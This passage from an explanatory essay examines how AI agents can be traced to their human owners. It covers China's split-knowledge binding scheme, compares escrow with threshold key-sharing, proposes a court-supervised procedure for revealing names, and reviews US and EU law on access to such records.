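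The argument is right about lawsuits but too strong about compensation in general. A tenant who paid the deposit by card may get it back from her bank even if nobody finds the scammer. A deployer could refund her, or she could receive a separate deposit that the agent forfeits for cheating. Attribution can also fail to get her any money because, as the paper accepts, a trace may end at a straw principal who can't pay. A scheme should therefore reveal a name only when refunds and forfeited deposits aren't enough.

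### How China's system divides the knowledge

The Chinese system is for agents that run on their owner's computer, phone or private cloud. Suppose Ana lives in China and runs her agent on a laptop. She would link it to herself like this:

1. She opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution attached to the government's main economic planning agency. The app sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which is China's police ministry.
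2. The ministry checks her identity, including her face. It sends SIC a confirmation that she is a real person and a reference number, say R58. Ana's number at SIC stays the same, but any other organisation would receive a different one for her.
3. SIC gives her a personal identifier without learning her name.
4. She installs SIC's connector software next to her agent. The agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one with SIC.
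5. SIC signs a credential that links the agent's key to her personal identifier. The operator of China's .cn domain gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

To add another agent, Ana repeats only the last two steps. A company follows a similar process, but the national register of organisations, rather than the ministry, checks its identity.

When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, the connector generates a proof that a verified person stands behind it. The service stores the proof, which contains neither Ana's name nor R58. The knowledge needed to identify her is then divided as follows:

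| Body | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | R58 is Ana | Which agents she has |
| State Information Center | R58's personal identifier, and the keys and addresses of R58's agents | That R58 is Ana |
| .cn operator | The agent's address and public key | R58 or Ana's name |
| A service | What the agent asked for | R58 or Ana's name |

Suppose a tenant complains that this agent took her deposit. A legal authority orders SIC to provide the agent's reference number, and SIC gives R58. The authority then orders the ministry to say who R58 is. Only the authority learns both the name and the agent involved, because SIC never learns the name and the ministry never learns which agent it was.

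The paper calls this arrangement split-knowledge binding. It protects owners against companies, which can't leak or sell names they never had. SIC holds the agents' records and the ministry's service holds the names, so a thief who broke into only one of them couldn't match agents to their owners. That is a big improvement on Moltbook's database, which listed agents beside their owners' email addresses.

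### What the split does not prevent

The barrier between the two agencies is institutional, not cryptographic. They have separate mandates and superiors but belong to the same state. The paper states that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both, and that no technical control would reject an improper request from an authority with the power to make it.

Finding out who is behind an agent may be even easier in a criminal case. The paper treats the tracing authority as separate from both agencies, but the ministry that holds the names also runs the police. If police officers can use their own ministry's service, they need cooperation from only one outside body, SIC.

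SIC can also link all of a person's agents. If Ana has one agent for shopping and another for medical appointments, both lead to R58, so SIC can combine them into a single pseudonymous profile. A single order to the ministry would add her name to that profile. Using a different reference number for each agent would prevent this linking but make it harder to cut off all of an offender's agents at once. The paper describes this trade-off but doesn't resolve it.

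If one of Ana's helpers took the deposit using its parent agent's key, the trace would still lead to her, but it wouldn't show which helper took it.

SIC can also block every agent linked to a reference number without knowing whose number it is. Only authorised government agencies may request this, but the paper doesn't settle which agencies qualify or how a blocked person could appeal.

All four authors have ties to the system. Lead author Yifan He heads Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that runs it. The other three work for the .cn operator, the national register of organisations and SIC. The paper discloses these interests and acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the system or check it beyond the published description. The weaknesses it reports are therefore more convincing than its claims that the parts work as described.

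### Whether the system has launched

According to the paper, the system was due to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026. No launch announcement had surfaced by early December, so there is no evidence yet of how the system performs or how often officials use it to trace people.

Other Chinese schemes have moved ahead. In July officials issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents under new national standards (Lin and Zhang, *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, 2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, runs a separate network that registers agents and checks their identities. It began trials in Beijing and then, in September, in Xiamen (新华网, *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行*, 2026), and has since opened to the public (证券时报, *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*).

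In November, 11 Chinese government bodies published rules, effective 1 March 2027, for a blockchain-based digital identity. The police ministry will verify individuals, and the rules encourage the use of these identities for agents, according to IT之家's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》，2027 年 3 月 1 日起施行* (2026). Companies may not use records of identity checks for profiling or targeted marketing. The bodies that verify people must keep full verification records for regulators and auditors, according to unwire.hk's *內地數碼身份新規 2027 年 3 月 1 日施行 港澳居民可憑回鄉證申請* (2026). The rules limit companies more tightly than the state, as split-knowledge binding does.

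It isn't clear how long agent IDs in China will remain voluntary. According to the paper, no law requires anyone to link an agent through SIC. But in November the industry ministry told manufacturers that agents on phones, tablets and similar devices should carry a unique identity code based on the national standards, according to IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*. An agent's code needn't reveal its owner, but it would make it easier to require a link between agent and owner later. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers but doesn't prescribe how agents will prove whom they act for, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

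### Three ways to hold the key to a name

The Chinese paper compares its own model, state escrow, with two others. One is the user-held model, which the EU's identity wallets follow. Users keep their own credentials and decide what to reveal, so they don't have to trust an official with their names. But a scammer can also refuse to reveal his name, and his victim has no other way to get it.

State escrow can reveal a scammer's name without the scammer's cooperation, and it hides names from every service. But the state can misuse its power to look up names.

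In the threshold model, several parties hold shares of a key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to open a record. Suppose the key to Ana's encrypted name is 9, and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The scheme uses a straight line that starts at 9, such as *y* = 9 + 4*x*, and gives the parties its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 13, 17 and 21. If the first and third parties combine their shares, they can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 a step, so it must start at 13 − 4 = 9. A party that holds only 13 can't find the key, because a line from any starting point could pass through that value. Real systems use large numbers and work with remainders, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

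The choice of threshold affects honest requests as well as improper ones. Suppose each party has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request and a 5% chance of being unable to answer a proper one, and that these chances are independent:

| Who must cooperate | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two | 1% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
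| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |

On the invented figures, three of five is the better choice, but only if the parties are independent. If one minister could order all five to comply, and had a 10% chance of abusing that power, the risk would be back at 10%. The paper makes a similar point, that the state would in practice appoint the parties. A better group might include a court, a privacy regulator and a consumer organisation that the government can't dismiss.

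The paper concedes that a threshold prevents abuse better, but says China's system doesn't use one because that would have required rebuilding the national identity service. The difference matters most for mass tracing. If SIC and the ministry each handed over a copy of their table, the recipient could look up every agent without asking again. In a well-designed threshold system, each party does its part of the decryption without giving up its share, so the parties must cooperate again for every trace.

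### Companies or the state as the greater threat

The paper bases the choice between the models on whether the principal has more to fear from companies or from the state. It favours escrow if companies are the greater threat, because escrow keeps names away from them, and favours leaving identity with the user if the state is. It adds that escrow is easier to justify where agents' acts have serious legal consequences, and that courts must be able to restrain whoever does the tracing. Where courts can't, it advises "do not deploy escrow here". The paper deliberately doesn't judge whether China meets this condition.

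The question is useful, but the same person may answer it differently for different tasks. When Ana looks for a flat, she has more to fear from landlords who share data than from the state. When she books fertility treatment, the state may be the greater threat if it restricts that treatment. A scheme could hold her identity in escrow for the flat search and let the clinic accept a credential that nobody can trace.

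The main objections to escrow come from a long dispute over government access to encrypted data. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials decrypt them with a court's permission. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, much as China divides knowledge of who is behind an agent. The following year the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, and the plan eventually failed.

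In reports published in 1997 and 2015, Hal Abelson and other security experts set out the wider case against such access. It creates an attractive target for attackers, adds complexity that leads to security flaws, and sets a precedent for other governments. The Chinese paper replies to each point:

- On the target, it argues that two agencies solve the problem, since neither holds a complete record. This seems too confident. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had got into several American phone companies, and the intruders reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. An attacker who can break into several companies might also manage two agencies.
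- On complexity, it claims only a partial answer, because its system divides duties between offices without adding new cryptography.
- On precedent, it has no answer in the design, and accepts that building a tracing system can make tracing normal.

Identity escrow exposes less than access to encrypted messages, because it reveals a name and not what someone wrote. But often the behaviour records already exist and lack only a name. Services in the Chinese system keep records under an address that is the same at every service, so one trace can link all of those records to Ana.

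### A procedure for opening the record

Hadfield and colleagues would let a neutral third party disclose escrowed data only if an agent caused harm, and only "in response to due process of law". A designer still has to decide what that process is. It could work like this:

1. Police, prosecutors and people with a legal claim may apply, but a judge must approve each request. A service may not obtain a name just because its terms allow it.
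2. The applicant identifies one agent and one act, and provides the signed record and evidence of harm. They must explain why a refund or a block wouldn't be enough. A request for every agent that contacted a fertility clinic would fail.
3. The register forwards a notice to the principal, who has 14 days to object under her pseudonym. In a criminal case the judge may delay the notice for up to 90 days at a time, if it would let a suspect flee or destroy evidence.
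4. If the judge approves, the register releases a name and an address for legal papers. It doesn't reveal the person's other agents or pseudonyms.
5. Twice a year the register publishes how many requests it received from each kind of applicant, how many succeeded, how many people they identified and how often a judge delayed the notice.
6. Anyone who lies to obtain a name, or uses it for another purpose, must compensate the person and may face prosecution. An official who does so also loses the right to apply.

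American courts already use similar tests when someone sues an anonymous internet user. In 2001, a New Jersey appeals court ruled in *Dendrite v. Doe* that the claimant must try to notify the user, identify the exact statements at issue and produce enough evidence to support a case. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case against the user's right to speak anonymously.

This process might cost more than a tenant's €600 deposit. The register could reduce the cost by delivering a claim to the principal under her pseudonym. She could repay the money or defend herself without identifying herself, and the tenant would apply for her name only if she did neither.

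This procedure differs most from China's in how it handles notice. The Chinese system doesn't notify the person it traces, which the paper lists as a limitation. According to the paper, neither agency knows that anyone has connected a person with an agent, so only the legal authority could tell her. But SIC knows when somebody asks for the reference number behind an agent. It could send a notice to that agent's address, after a delay if a judge ordered one, without learning Ana's name.

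The agencies' separate logs also make misuse hard to detect, because under the current design only someone with both halves of the secret can combine them to check a whole trace. A court could give each approved request a random case number, which both agencies would have to record. An auditor could then compare the logged case numbers with the court's list without seeing reference numbers or names. This would expose lookups that no judge had approved, as long as the agencies logged them.

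The register's operator must also check who is asking. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer details to hackers who had forged emergency requests from the police. The operator could confirm a request by calling the court on a number it already had, even when the request was urgent.

A low number of traces could mean that the system deters abuse, that it is new, or that few people use it, so the Chinese paper rules out in advance treating this as success. The same caution applies to the low number of requests to ICANN's service for hidden domain records.

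### What courts and US law would allow

A register's rules can't bind a court. The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations in the *New York Times*'s copyright case, described in the previous section, shows how a court could bypass the procedure above. The order didn't require anyone's name to be disclosed, so it wouldn't have triggered a procedure that protects names. It also wasn't limited to one person or one act. At least one user tried to intervene to protect his conversations, but the judge denied his request.

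In November 2025 the court went further and ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld that order in January 2026. The court restricted how the lawyers could use the conversations, but the re-identification experiments described earlier show that removing names protects people less than it used to.

Even if holders normally preserve only the records of a disputed act, a court can order them to preserve more, so keeping fewer records is the better protection. An issuer that keeps only a customer list has no records of agents' errands to preserve. But if it keeps token logs for even 24 hours, a court could order it to stop deleting them, and the logs would become a lasting record.

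US law also gives weak protection to records that people leave with companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't protect a customer's bank records, because the customer has shared the information with the bank. The Court extended this reasoning to dialled phone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history, because that history reveals so much about a person's life. A year of linked records of an agent's errands is similar. But Ana chose to use an agent, as a customer chooses a bank, and the Court called its *Carpenter* ruling narrow, so it may not protect her records.

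The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds some protection. If it applied to Ana's deployer and issuer, an investigator would usually need the following:

| Record | What the investigator needs | Does a judge approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's name, address and payment details | Subpoena | Often not |
| Which services her agent contacted | Court order based on specific facts, and perhaps a warrant after *Carpenter* | Yes |
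| What she told her agent | Warrant, in practice | Yes |

The Act doesn't require the government to tell Ana when it obtains her name this way. The law therefore gives the least protection to her name, which is what escrow exists to protect. The Act also covers only certain communication and computing services, which might not include a register of agent IDs. If the register isn't covered, a subpoena might be enough to obtain its other records too.

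The design by Hadfield and colleagues may be possible to build without a new law. But if the operator of an American register promised to reveal names only on a judge's order, a valid subpoena would force it to break that promise or go to court. Splitting the records between two companies would help protect them from thieves and curious employees, but an investigator could subpoena both companies. A legislature would have to pass a law to guarantee that a judge reviews every request for a name.

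Tracing across borders raises the same question about whose safeguards apply. The Chinese paper predicts that countries with strong courts will have to refuse requests from countries without them, and that agent identities will stop working between the two groups. Within the EU, by contrast, a prosecutor in one member state has been able since August 2026 to order a company in another to identify a user, normally within ten days, without a judge's approval. The prosecutor must tell the user, but may delay doing so to protect the investigation. If Ana's issuer were in Ireland and the law covered it, a Spanish prosecutor could order it to reveal who was behind her agent.
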